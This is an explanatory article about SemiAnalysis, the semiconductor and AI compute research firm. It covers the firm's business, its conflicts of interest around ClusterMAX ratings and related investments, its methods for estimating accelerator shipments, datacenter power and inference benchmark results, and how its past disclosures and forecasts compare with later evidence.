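# SemiAnalysis: the semiconductor and AI compute research firm, and how far to rely on its figures

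## What SemiAnalysis is, who pays for it, and its conflicts of interest

SemiAnalysis is a research and consulting firm that covers semiconductors and the computing used for artificial intelligence. Dylan Patel founded it in 2020 and is still its chief executive and chief analyst. The firm estimates how many AI chips the industry makes, who owns them and how much datacenter power is available to run them. Its figures appear in news stories, investment notes, policy papers and forecasts of AI progress.

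Outsiders rely on estimates because chip companies and AI labs publish little. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not how many chips each customer received, and AI labs seldom state the size of their clusters, the large groups of chips that work together on one job. SemiAnalysis calls the public record behind the industry's spending "thin". It says it fills the gap by tracking supply chains, monitoring chip factories and datacenters, and sending staff to more than 40 conferences a year. SemiAnalysis sells estimates, so it has an incentive to stress the need for them, but that need is hard to dispute.

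An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the accelerator's processor and is often the part in shortest supply. Advanced packaging joins processor dies and HBM stacks into one finished accelerator. An owner's installed base is all the accelerators it has in place at a given date. Critical IT power is the electrical capacity available to a datacenter's computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, and are the biggest buyers of accelerators. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Export controls are the US rules that limit which chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China and some other countries.

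### From one-person newsletter to data vendor

Patel started the firm alone after a job at a financial company. Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), which draws on a profile of Patel in The Information, says Patel worked much like a reporter, going to industry conferences, asking many questions and keeping up contacts. Detailed pieces on less-watched chip companies such as MediaTek, and a critical report on Tesla's Dojo D1 chip, attracted the first readers. In February 2023 Patel published an analysis of what AI would do to search engines and their costs, and soon afterwards noticed that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had subscribed. A few months later Patel published an internal Google memo about the threat from open-source AI. The memo had been circulating on the chat service Discord, and insiders confirmed it was genuine before Patel published it.

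By April 2026 the firm had 85 staff in 11 countries. The Information reported that it expected revenue of more than $100 million for 2026, up from $20 million in 2025. Both revenue figures come from the firm itself, and the 2026 figure was a forecast made with most of the year left.

Newsletter subscriptions cannot account for much of that money, and the rest comes from institutions. In April 2026 the newsletter had over 250,000 subscribers, and full access cost $500 a year. It would need 200,000 paying readers to bring in $100 million, but according to Wallstreetcn only a minority of subscribers pay.

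Those institutions mostly buy data. SemiAnalysis offers fourteen industry models, which are datasets of estimates and forecasts licensed separately from the newsletter. One tracks accelerators and HBM, including shipments and installed base for more than 60 individual customers. Another tracks datacenters, and SemiAnalysis says it now covers more than 6,500 structures and identifies the end customer for each megawatt. Others cover memory chips, chip factories, the finances of AI clouds, and the cost of putting datacenters in orbit. Institutions can also pull the data into their own software.

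Besides its models, the firm sells Core Research, a series of weekly and occasional reports for investors. SemiAnalysis promises that each report identifies the implications for particular companies and models what drives their earnings. The consulting arm does custom projects and technical due diligence, checking a chip, cluster or cloud company for someone about to put money into it.

A newsletter subscription includes neither the models nor Core Research, so newsletter charts often use data that readers cannot access. For example, one chart in the firm's September 2026 ranking of cloud providers comes from a dashboard that only subscribers to one of the industry models can use. A policy analyst who cites such a chart usually can't check the data behind it, while a hedge fund with a license can do so and complain about errors.

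### Clients who are also subjects

Many of SemiAnalysis's customers are companies it writes about. The firm tells job applicants that it works with hyperscalers, neoclouds, government agencies and many of the world's largest hedge funds, and that private equity and venture capital firms hire it for consulting. Wallstreetcn reports that internal teams at Nvidia are also customers. Patel makes a broader claim, saying, "Every major company in the world pays for our data and reports."

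These customers have different interests. An investor who trades on a shipment estimate loses money if the estimate is wrong, so income from investors gives SemiAnalysis a reason to be accurate. A chipmaker or neocloud that buys the data may also care how SemiAnalysis rates its products. Much of the firm's raw material comes from people inside these companies, so they can hurt it by withholding access as well as fees.

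There is some evidence that the firm will risk this. According to The Information, Patel said Nvidia briefly barred him from its events after he published some of what it planned to present at a conference. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang praised Patel from the stage and, by Patel's account, spent five minutes on a SemiAnalysis performance test that gave Nvidia top marks. Several days later the firm published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips. Criticism has also brought the firm access. After it published a critical article about AMD's MI300X accelerator, AMD's chief executive Lisa Su arranged a 90-minute meeting with Patel in less than a day.

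The companies discussed so far are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and a SemiAnalysis article is only an irritation to them. A startup, however, can gain a good deal from one favorable mention in a newsletter read across the industry, and Patel partly owns about 20 startups, according to Wallstreetcn. They include Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company that Mira Murati founded, and Enfabrica, a chip startup that made a deal worth over $900 million with Nvidia in September 2025 for its technology and staff.

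### ClusterMAX as a test case

Any effect of these conflicts would be clearest in ClusterMAX, the firm's rating system for companies that rent out accelerators. According to SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*, staff run real workloads on each provider's machines, read its documentation and security certificates, and interview customers. They then judge the provider on ten criteria: security, lifecycle, orchestration (the software that assigns jobs to machines), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. Each provider receives a single grade. The top grade is Platinum, followed by Gold, Silver and Bronze, the lowest tier that SemiAnalysis directly recommends. Below these are "Underperforming" and, for services the staff could not test, "Unavailable".

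Each provider is graded relative to its peers, and the published description gives no formula for combining the ten criteria into one medal. The graders therefore have to use judgment, some of it commercial. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) lists the fact that Nebius consistently charges more than its competitors as one reason the provider rose to Platinum. Higher prices may be a good sign of quality, but a grader with an interest in the result could give them slightly more or less weight without falsifying anything.

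Providers value the grades enough to advertise them. CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* is a marketing page about its top grade and features a conversation between Patel and CoreWeave's chief technology officer. Fluidstack announced its Gold grade as evidence of how well it executes.

Fluidstack's ClusterMAX rating raises a conflict-of-interest concern. According to Wallstreetcn, Patel had set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that pools investors' money for one deal, for Fluidstack, a neocloud. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis published the second edition of ClusterMAX, and Fluidstack entered it for the first time at Gold. Only six of 84 providers reached Gold or Platinum. In response to the suspicion that his investments influence the ratings, Patel points to Prime Intellect, another company in which he invested, which got only a Bronze. Prime Intellect's co-founder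 Vincent Weisser supports him, saying Patel can act "independently of his financial interests".

This answer is weaker than it seems, because Bronze is a better grade than it sounds. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* shows that the second edition awarded one Platinum, five Gold, 12 Silver and 19 Bronze medals among 85 listed providers. The other 48 got no medal, some because nobody could test them. A Bronze therefore put Prime Intellect in the top half of the list and gave it a recommendation. The size of Patel's stake in each company also matters, since a biased rater would favor the company in which he had the larger stake, but Wallstreetcn gives no figure for either. Weisser's statement carries some weight because a founder with a middling grade has reason to complain, but he is also speaking about one of his own shareholders.

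The two cases rule out the simplest kind of bias, in which every company Patel partly owns automatically gets the top grade. They don't show whether Fluidstack deserved its Gold or was graded generously. Comparing the grades of all the providers in which Patel or the firm has an interest with those of similar providers in which they have none could give better evidence, as could having an outside group repeat the tests on Fluidstack's machines.

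In the third edition (September 2026), Nanos and colleagues moved Fluidstack from Gold to "Unavailable". Under the previous edition's definitions, that label covers services that are sold out, closed to the public or otherwise impossible to test, so it is not a judgment of quality. The executive summary gives no reason for the move. The change also meant that SemiAnalysis did not have to grade a company for which its founder had raised money, but nothing in the summary connects the two.

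### The Zhou lawsuits

Fluidstack is also at the center of a legal dispute. Early in 2026 Patel fired an employee, Wei Zhou, and the two sides then sued each other. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of Zhou's complaint, Patel raised money for Fluidstack and later asked Zhou to put internal information about the company into SemiAnalysis research reports. Zhou says he feared this might be illegal and that Patel fired him for refusing. According to the counterclaim, Patel fired him for being rude to colleagues, coming to work drunk and committing other infractions.

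Both sides declined to comment when the profile appeared in April 2026, and no judge had then ruled on the competing claims in their court papers. If Zhou's account is right, clients were paying for research that the founder had tried to shape around his own investment, which is more serious than a flattering medal. The suit is not evidence about the research if the counterclaim is right.

The dispute led several clients to call and ask how SemiAnalysis handles their information, according to a person with knowledge of the matter, who said the firm planned to commission an outside report on its data practices to reassure them. Their worry is understandable, because SemiAnalysis gets information from some companies and sells research to others that compete with them or trade their shares.

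### A fund, an ETF and an acquisition

Until mid-2026, the known conflicts mostly concerned Patel's personal holdings. Since then, investment products have also carried the firm's name. Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026) records a notice filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 29 July 2026. The fund claimed two exemptions from the rules for registered investment companies, one for funds with a limited number of investors and one for funds open only to wealthy or institutional buyers. The record doesn't include the amount raised or what the fund will buy. Pipeline Road's *GCW Access-SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I Files SEC Notice* (2026) describes a second notice from a week later. The name of this second fund suggests that it lets another firm's clients invest in the first.

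In early June 2026, SemiAnalysis predicted in a report that low yields and delays would push volume production of co-packaged optics, a technique that places optical links right beside the processor, back to 2028 or 2029. Shares in optical companies then fell in Taiwan and the United States. At the end of the month, SemiAnalysis and the fund company Tema launched an optics exchange-traded fund (ETF), a basket of shares that anyone can buy on the stock market. TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026) reported the accusation that SemiAnalysis was acting as both player and referee by talking the sector down and then offering a way to buy in at the bottom.

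The accusation rests on timing. New funds usually take months to prepare, so the firm probably knew about the ETF when it published the report, and readers could fairly expect to be told. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong or that anyone at SemiAnalysis traded on it. People will at least be able to check the forecast of a delay to 2028 or 2029.

In September SemiAnalysis bought Citrini Research, a stock-market research firm with about 260,000 newsletter subscribers. 董, in *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini*, relays Bloomberg's report that the two founders confirmed the deal on 11 September, at an undisclosed price. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, remains its chief executive, with some operating independence. 龙, in *周期股总在“最便宜”时见顶*, reports that by late October Citrini had sharply cut its semiconductor positions, held some short positions (bets that a price will fall), and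 was betting on Meta and against Google. SemiAnalysis covers both companies and has hyperscalers as clients.

### What the compliance policy covers

The firm's published safeguards deal mainly with share trading. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* describes a program set up with help from an outside compliance firm, including yearly training on subjects such as material non-public information (facts that would move a share price if the market knew them). Staff need advance approval for every personal trade. They also face restrictions on a list of hundreds of semiconductor and AI securities, and on any others that feature prominently in recent or upcoming articles. A second, otherwise similar version on the newsletter's site, *Compliance Policies*, mentions account monitoring and the restricted list but not advance approval. Neither version is dated.

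For ordinary shares, these rules are serious and stricter than those of most newsletters. A supervisory analyst, someone with a regulatory qualification for approving research, also reviews the firm's institutional research before publication, but not its newsletter. Journalists and policy analysts mostly read the newsletter. The ClusterMAX ratings also appear there, so Fluidstack's Gold rating did not have to pass that review.

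It is unclear whether these rules cover private holdings. Startup shares are legally securities, so a broad reading of "securities related to the Semiconductor and AI sector" could include them. But the monitored trading accounts and the list of hundreds of names suggest that the rules are meant for publicly traded stocks. Neither version mentions startup stakes, special purpose vehicles, the new fund or Citrini. Advance approval also would not address shares that someone already owns.

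The larger omission is that the SemiAnalysis policy does not promise to tell readers about a financial interest in a company it covers. A newsletter article about a startup or a neocloud might therefore not mention it if Patel owned part of the company. Wallstreetcn names only four of the companies in which he has invested or for which he has raised money. SemiAnalysis says that its research practices are "up to FINRA standards", but it is not a member of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerages. FINRA's rules require stock analysts at member firms to disclose a financial interest in a company they write about.

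## How the estimates of chips, datacenters and performance are made

A conflict of interest does the most harm where analysts have to use judgment. SemiAnalysis uses a good deal of judgment in the accelerator and datacenter megawatt counts it sells. It has less room for judgment in InferenceX, its public test of how fast chips run AI models, because anyone can read the code and logs.

### Counting accelerators twice

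SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* is an Excel workbook of quarterly figures for 22 vendors and more than 85 chips, with historical data from 2021 and forecasts to 2030. The analysts estimate the number of each chip in two ways, starting from opposite ends of the supply chain.

The supply count starts in the factories. A foundry such as TSMC prints processor dies on round silicon wafers, and each wafer that enters production is a wafer start. For each chip and quarter, the analysts estimate the wafer starts, how many dies fit on a wafer and what share of them work. They also estimate how much advanced packaging capacity each chip has booked, and how many HBM stacks SK hynix, Samsung and Micron plan to build. An accelerator needs dies, packaging and HBM, so the scarcest of them limits output:

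$$N = \min\left(\frac{D}{d},\ P,\ \frac{H}{h}\right)$$

N is the largest number of accelerators a vendor can make in a period. D is the number of working dies and d the number in each accelerator. P is the number of accelerators the packaging lines can finish. H is the number of HBM stacks available and h the number in each accelerator. This simple version ignores stockpiles and the months between steps.

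In a hypothetical example, analysts estimate that a vendor has 600,000 working dies and uses two per accelerator, enough for 300,000 accelerators. Its packaging lines can finish 250,000. It has 1.6 million HBM stacks and uses eight per accelerator, which limits it to 200,000. If the true number of dies were 20% lower than estimated, the limit would still be 200,000, but if the true number of HBM stacks were 20% lower, the limit would fall to 160,000.

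The estimate is therefore about as good as the figure for the scarcest part, which SemiAnalysis says is HBM for most accelerators. That figure is hard to determine because several vendors compete for the same memory and use different amounts of it. According to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), AMD's MI455X uses 12 stacks, while the competing Nvidia and Google chips use eight. At 12 stacks each, the 1.6 million stacks in the example would be enough for only 133,000 accelerators.

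The demand count covers actual shipments, which the analysts track separately from capacity. In 2024, investors hoped for $6–8 billion of AMD datacenter GPU sales, based on the company's packaging and HBM supply agreements, but AMD's guidance reached only $5 billion. According to Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, SemiAnalysis had noticed through its demand count Microsoft's disappointment with the chip and its lack of follow-on orders early that year. This is the firm's own account, given afterwards, but customers may indeed want fewer chips than a vendor can make.

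The analysts then reconcile the two counts into one figure for shipments and add up past shipments to get each owner's installed base. SemiAnalysis says shortages first show up as a gap between the counts. A gap could also come from unsold stock or a mistake, and the public description gives no rule for telling these causes apart. Someone who sees only the final figure in a news story can't tell how closely the two counts agreed.

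The last step is to estimate computing power from the number of chips. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, did this for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time. Its theoretical peak was 198 billion billion calculations per second (198 exaFLOP/s), using 8-bit numbers. Real training runs are much slower because chips sit idle until data arrives and parts fail. Even if each network link lasted five years on average, a new cluster of this size would have its first link failure after about 26 minutes. AI labs were getting up to 35% of the peak, which over 100 days comes to about 6 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is roughly 28 times what Patel and Nishball estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

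### Counting megawatts

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* covers over 200 companies, with historical data from 2017 and forecasts to 2032. The analysts find sites through property records and permits, often long before the owner announces them. Once building starts, software compares successive satellite images and flags cleared ground, foundations and steel. When the building's shell is complete, the analysts measure the roof, the rows of backup generators and the cooling plant to estimate how many megawatts the site can support. Utility filings and public-records requests then help show when the substation can deliver power. After the owner installs accelerators, the analysts compare the site with their shipment estimates.

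SemiAnalysis uses this evidence to set its own construction timeline for each site. When that timeline differs from the operator's stated plan, it explains why in a note to clients. It then totals the sites by operator and region, separates owned from leased capacity, and names the customer for each megawatt. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it also splits the megawatts in individual buildings between training and inference (running a finished model for users).

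A SemiAnalysis figure for a building's capacity deserves more trust than one for how much of it a particular AI lab uses. Generators and cooling units are visible from above, but the tenant's identity is not. Customers' names have to come from contracts, company statements or people with inside knowledge, and the split between training and inference is even harder to observe.

SemiAnalysis also uses its chip and datacenter models to inform each other. It converts its estimated chip shipments into power demand and compares the result with the datacenter capacity it has found. This reveals large contradictions, such as a company with more chips than it can power. It is weaker than an outside check, though, because an overestimate of shipments would also make a datacenter operator look short of power.

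SemiAnalysis based its older figures on narrower data. In March 2024 its own analysis covered over 3,500 datacenters, all in North America. For other regions it used totals from Structure Research, another research firm, and tracked only some notable sites itself.

### From megawatts to chips

Outsiders often use a datacenter's power to estimate how many chips it holds. They divide the critical IT power by the watts each chip needs, including its share of the power for surrounding equipment.

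Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, calculated that second number for the H100. The chip draws up to 700 watts. Other parts of the server, such as its processors, memory and network cards, add about 575 watts per chip. Storage, management servers and network switches bring the total to 1,389 watts per chip, so a cluster of 20,480 H100s needs 28.4 MW. The same report equates about 10 GW of critical IT power with 7.3 million H100s, or roughly 1,370 watts each, which matches the 1,389-watt figure apart from rounding.

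At 1,370 watts per chip, a 150 MW site can power about 110,000 H100s. Three months later, Patel and Nishball wrote that a cluster of 100,000 needs about 150 MW, or 1,500 watts per chip. The parts they list add up to about 1,400 watts: 700 for the chip, 575 for the rest of the server and roughly 10% for everything else. The difference may be a safety margin or the result of rounding.

| Watts per H100 | Basis | H100s in a 150 MW site |
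|---|---|---|
| 1,096 | 20% below 1,370 | 137,000 |
| 1,370 | 10 GW for 7.3 million chips | 110,000 |
| 1,389 | Parts listed in March 2024 | 108,000 |
| 1,500 | 150 MW for 100,000 chips | 100,000 |
| 1,644 | 20% above 1,370 | 91,000 |

A 20% error in watts per chip changes the estimated chip count by tens of thousands. Because watts per chip is the divisor, the count rises by 25% if the true figure is 20% lower, but falls by only 17% if it is 20% higher.

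Confusing a site's total power with its critical IT power can cause an equally large error. Press reports may give the total, which includes cooling. If cooling and other overhead took a fifth of the 150 MW, only 120 MW would be critical IT power, enough for about 88,000 H100s.

Estimates of yearly electricity use need further assumptions. In March, Patel and colleagues assumed that computing equipment runs at 80% of capacity on average and that cooling and other overhead add 25%. The two adjustments cancel out, so a site with 150 MW of critical IT power would draw 150 MW on average and use about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year. In June, Patel and Nishball gave 1.59 terawatt-hours for their 150 MW cluster, about a fifth more. Neither figure is unreasonable, but combining numbers from the two reports would mix different assumptions.

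### The AMD test that came before InferenceX

Chip counts also give little indication of how much work each chip does, and manufacturers' specifications are a poor guide. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen spent five months on their December 2024 comparison of AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200. AMD advertised 1,307 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, about a third more than Nvidia advertised for the H100. In tests of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training a language model, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion and the H100 about 720 trillion, making the AMD chip 14% slower. Patel and colleagues blamed AMD's software, and the MI300X reached even 620 trillion only with a custom version that an AMD engineer had put together.

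Shortly before publication, AMD asked for a delay so that the article could include results from an unfinished development version. The analysts agreed, but advised readers to go by the public release. Lisa Su acknowledged the software gaps when she met Patel after the article was published, according to his account in The Decoder's *AMD's software woes leave Nvidia unchallenged in AI chip market, study finds* (2024). By April 2025, Patel, Chen and Nishball thought AMD had "kicked into a higher gear" (*AMD 2.0*, 2025).

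By July 2026 Shan and colleagues had gone from giving AMD a 0% chance against Nvidia to giving it a "great chance", provided it solved two problems with production and internal computing capacity. They also said they met AMD's managers every couple of months to recommend changes, so SemiAnalysis now helps to improve the software it tests.

### How InferenceX works

A single test result goes out of date when the software improves. In October 2025 SemiAnalysis launched InferenceX, then called InferenceMAX, which repeats its tests whenever the software or settings change. It measures inference in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

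A chip that handles many requests at once produces more tokens in total but delivers them more slowly to each user. InferenceX plots this trade-off as a curve for each chip, with tokens per second per user on one axis and tokens per second per chip on the other. Dividing a chip's hourly cost by its hourly output gives the cost per token at each speed. Two chips' curves can cross, in which case each chip is better at some speeds.

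SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* links every point on the charts to the settings, the log and the public run that produced it, and anyone with the same hardware can repeat the test. The costs are harder to check because they depend on the firm's own price surveys and its paid model of what a chip costs to own and run. Users can enter their own costs instead.

Companies with a stake in the results provide much of what the tests need. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) thank Nvidia in *InferenceX v2* for access to close to 1,000 GPUs. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD helped tune the software for their own chips, and Nvidia maintains the program that generates the test requests. Public code and logs would make it hard to falsify a result unnoticed, but a company that supplies more engineers and machines can still get its chips better tuned. InferenceX therefore measures a vendor's software effort as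 well as its hardware, which is useful to a buyer whose own software is equally well tuned.

The second version sent random text in requests of fixed length and switched off the caching that lets a chip reuse work from earlier in a conversation. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that this did not fully represent real use. In August 2026, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) added a test that replays 393 coding sessions recorded at SemiAnalysis. It replaces the private text but keeps the length and timing of the requests and the overlap between them. This is much closer to how coding agents use chips, although all the sessions come from one firm's staff.

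### What it found, and AMD's objection

In SemiAnalysis's February 2026 results, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, produced up to 100 times as many tokens per chip as the H100 when running the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. That comparison used 4-bit numbers on the new chips and 8-bit numbers on the old ones. With 8-bit numbers on both, the GB300 produced up to 65 times as many. The gain also depended on how fast each user received tokens. After allowing for the higher cost of Nvidia's newer chips, Patel and colleagues found that tokens per dollar improved by a factor of 9.7 at 40 tokens per second per user and 65 at 116. The biggest gains come at speeds where the H100 performs badly, so a buyer who doesn't need those speeds should expect a smaller gain.

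AMD's MI355X was competitive with Nvidia's B200 when both used 8-bit numbers and the same open-source software. It fell well behind when the testers combined 4-bit numbers with the methods leading AI labs use to spread work across many chips.

In March 2026 Nvidia used InferenceX data at its annual conference to advertise costs per token 35 times lower than on its previous generation of chips, with the costs of the "competition" between the two. AMD objected in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) that Nvidia had picked favorable settings, including 4-bit numbers and multi-token prediction, in which a model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. AMD said that with 8-bit numbers and no multi-token prediction, its MI355X was cheaper per token than Nvidia's GB300 at 60 or more tokens per second per user.

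AMD was right that settings matter. In SemiAnalysis's February results, multi-token prediction alone cut the GB300's cost at one speed from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. But AMD chose settings that favored its own chips. Its main comparison ran models in 8-bit, and Patel and colleagues had already written in February that most leading labs and inference providers no longer did this. AMD did not dispute SemiAnalysis's measurements. It called InferenceX independent and used its results as evidence, and both AMD and NVIDIA have since used InferenceX results to promote their chips.

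The August results depended heavily on software and timing. On GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, Quilici and colleagues found Nvidia's chips up to five times cheaper than AMD's at 150 tokens per second per user when both ran the same open-source software. With AMD's own software, AMD's MI355X was cheaper than Nvidia's GB300 over part of the range. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* describes the fivefold gap as "a snapshot, not a verdict". SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that AMD's chip matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar in one comparison until 21 August, when software updates put Nvidia ahead. An InferenceX result should therefore always come with its date, model, speed and software.

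### Epoch AI's public datacenter estimates

Outsiders can't inspect the paid datacenter model in this way, but they can compare it with a public one. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes estimates for large AI datacenters along with its evidence and formulas. Its *Methodology* starts with satellite images, permits and company statements, much as SemiAnalysis does. Researchers find the cooling units outside a building, estimate each one's capacity from its size and fans, and convert the total into critical IT power. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

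A reader can repeat that calculation or change an assumption. Epoch AI also publishes its mistakes. It first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, for example, because it had misidentified the cooling equipment. By its own analysis, 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 150 MW, that means a range of about 107 to 210 MW. SemiAnalysis's public description of its datacenter model gives no margin of error, so a reader can't assume the margin is small. Only clients get the workbook and a call about its methods.

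SemiAnalysis's advantage over Epoch AI is its broader coverage. Epoch AI covers 96 datacenters, which it estimates hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It also says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site, which is information SemiAnalysis offers to provide.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI get similar results when they estimate the number of chips from a site's power capacity. Epoch AI adds 14% to the power of AI servers to cover other computing equipment. Adding 14% to SemiAnalysis's server figure of 1,275 watts per H100 gives about 1,450 watts, or about 103,000 chips in a 150 MW site. The methods are not fully independent, since Epoch AI used a SemiAnalysis figure for cooling and other overhead as one of its inputs.

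Epoch AI publishes power figures for individual sites, including 1,037 MW for Amazon's New Carlisle datacenter in Indiana, 946 MW for Colossus 2 in Memphis and 824 MW for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Outsiders can compare these with SemiAnalysis's figures only when SemiAnalysis publishes its own in its newsletter. Both figures must refer to the same date and the same kind of power. For example, the 96 sites Epoch AI covers have 15.1 GW of critical IT power, but 19.6 GW including cooling and other overhead.

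Estimating a site's computing capacity requires knowing which chips it uses as well as how much power it has. Colossus 2 has less power than New Carlisle, but Epoch AI estimates its capacity as equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, against 818,000 for New Carlisle, because the two sites use different chips. Colossus 2 needs only about 850 watts for each H100's worth of computing, so applying the 2024 ratio of 1,370 watts would underestimate its capacity by more than a third.

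## How its disclosures and forecasts have turned out

Readers who can't inspect SemiAnalysis's paid models can still compare its older claims with what came out later. Some of those claims are disclosures of existing facts that companies had kept private, and others are forecasts. The accuracy of a disclosure depends mainly on SemiAnalysis's sources, while a forecast also depends on its judgment about how fast companies will build and buy. A good record on disclosures is therefore only weak evidence that its forecasts are reliable.

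### GPT-4's size and design

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without revealing its size. That July, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that it had more than a trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. They also wrote that it was sparse, meaning it used only some of its parameters for each token. A dense model must load every parameter from memory for each token it writes. Patel and Wong calculated that even eight H100 chips could not do this for a trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second, yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips.

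The details were behind a paywall, but they leaked within a day. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, or sub-networks, of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which handle each token. It also lists 13 trillion tokens of training data and a training cost of about $63 million.

Jensen Huang said in a March 2024 keynote that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024). An NVIDIA technical article also uses a model called "GPT-MoE-1.8T" as an example, without naming GPT-4. MoE stands for mixture of experts, the kind of sparse design described in the leak.

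The total is therefore very probably right. Nvidia supplied OpenAI's chips and had good reason to know, although Huang may have been repeating a number that was already widely circulated. George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving startup, had given a similar total in June 2023, before SemiAnalysis published its own. He said GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. SemiAnalysis's sixteen experts of 111 billion come to 1.78 trillion, so the two accounts nearly agree on the size but disagree on the design. Nvidia's label is consistent with both accounts and doesn't help verify the figures for training data or cost.

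### The Blackwell delay

*Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 4 August 2024) reported that Nvidia was having major trouble producing its next accelerators, the Blackwell family, in volume. It attributed the trouble to the advanced packaging. Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use a TSMC method that connects dies through small silicon bridges embedded in another material. The parts expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can warp the package. The article also passed on rumors that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and some of the die's metal layers, and named the redesign as a main cause of a delay of several months.

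The Information had reported the delay two days earlier, according to CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues*. SemiAnalysis says it told clients of its accelerator model about the delay on 22 July, but only those clients can confirm this.

Nvidia confirmed part of the story on 28 August. Fierce Sensors reports that its finance chief, Colette Kress, wrote that the company had changed Blackwell's mask, the template for printing the chip's circuits, "to improve production yield". Nvidia planned to start increasing production in the fourth quarter. It did not call this a delay, and Fortune (2024) noted that the new date was still within the period Nvidia had announced, though at the end. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* reports that delivery of the main 72-chip racks slipped from early November to January, then moved up to the first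 week of December.

SemiAnalysis was right that Nvidia had a production problem and had to change the chip. By Culpium's schedule, the first racks were only about a month late, but Patel and colleagues had written that the problem would affect volumes more than first shipments.

SemiAnalysis's product forecasts look worse. It wrote that Nvidia was effectively canceling the B100 and B200 for eight-chip servers, apart from small early volumes, and would replace them with a simpler chip called the B200A. But the B200 became common enough for SemiAnalysis to use it as a standard chip in InferenceX. The forecast was probably wrong, though Nvidia doesn't publish how many B200s it sold in eight-chip servers.

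### Claude 3.5 Opus

SemiAnalysis's account of Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic announced but never released, has held up less well. In *Scaling Laws*, published in December 2024, Patel, Nishball and colleagues disputed that the model had failed. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Bloomberg and The Information had reported that Anthropic held the model back because its performance was disappointing, while SemiAnalysis said Anthropic wanted to use it to improve smaller models. Understanding AI thought both explanations could be true, since a company with a dramatically better model would release it even at a high price.

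Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the natural candidate for a smaller model that benefited. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that Anthropic had used any "larger or more expensive model" in training Sonnet. The programmer Simon Willison noted that this was new information and quoted Amodei as adding "contrary to some rumors".

Amodei had an interest in how people saw Anthropic's methods, but he was in a position to know, and his denial was broad and specific. SemiAnalysis was probably wrong if it meant the same Sonnet he did. Some doubt remains because Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and Amodei didn't distinguish between them in his denial. He also didn't say whether Opus helped to train any other model.

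### Forecasts that have come due

In August 2023 SemiAnalysis predicted that Google would soon overtake OpenAI in the computing used to train a model. SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* still lists the headline, which included the words "Gemini Smashes GPT-4 By 5X". Google announced Gemini Ultra that December. Epoch AI has estimated that its training took about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, about 2.4 times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. SemiAnalysis was right that Google would take the lead, but apparently predicted a lead about twice as large as the real one. Epoch AI's figures are uncertain too, and if the true ratio is twice its estimate, the forecast was about right.

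The March 2024 forecast of datacenter power is harder to assess. Patel and colleagues expected worldwide demand for critical IT power to rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW by 2026, with AI using about 40 GW of that. They calculated this from the chips they expected vendors to ship, so it was a forecast of demand, not of finished buildings.

Epoch AI's public data allow a rough check on the AI part. If the 15.1 GW at the 96 sites in the data supports 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and other sites need the same power for each unit of computing, the world total would be about 33 GW. Given the uncertainty in the 46% share, the total could be anywhere from 19 to 50 GW, and a forecast of 40 GW is well within that range. The true figure is probably toward the upper end, because smaller and older sites tend to have less efficient chips.

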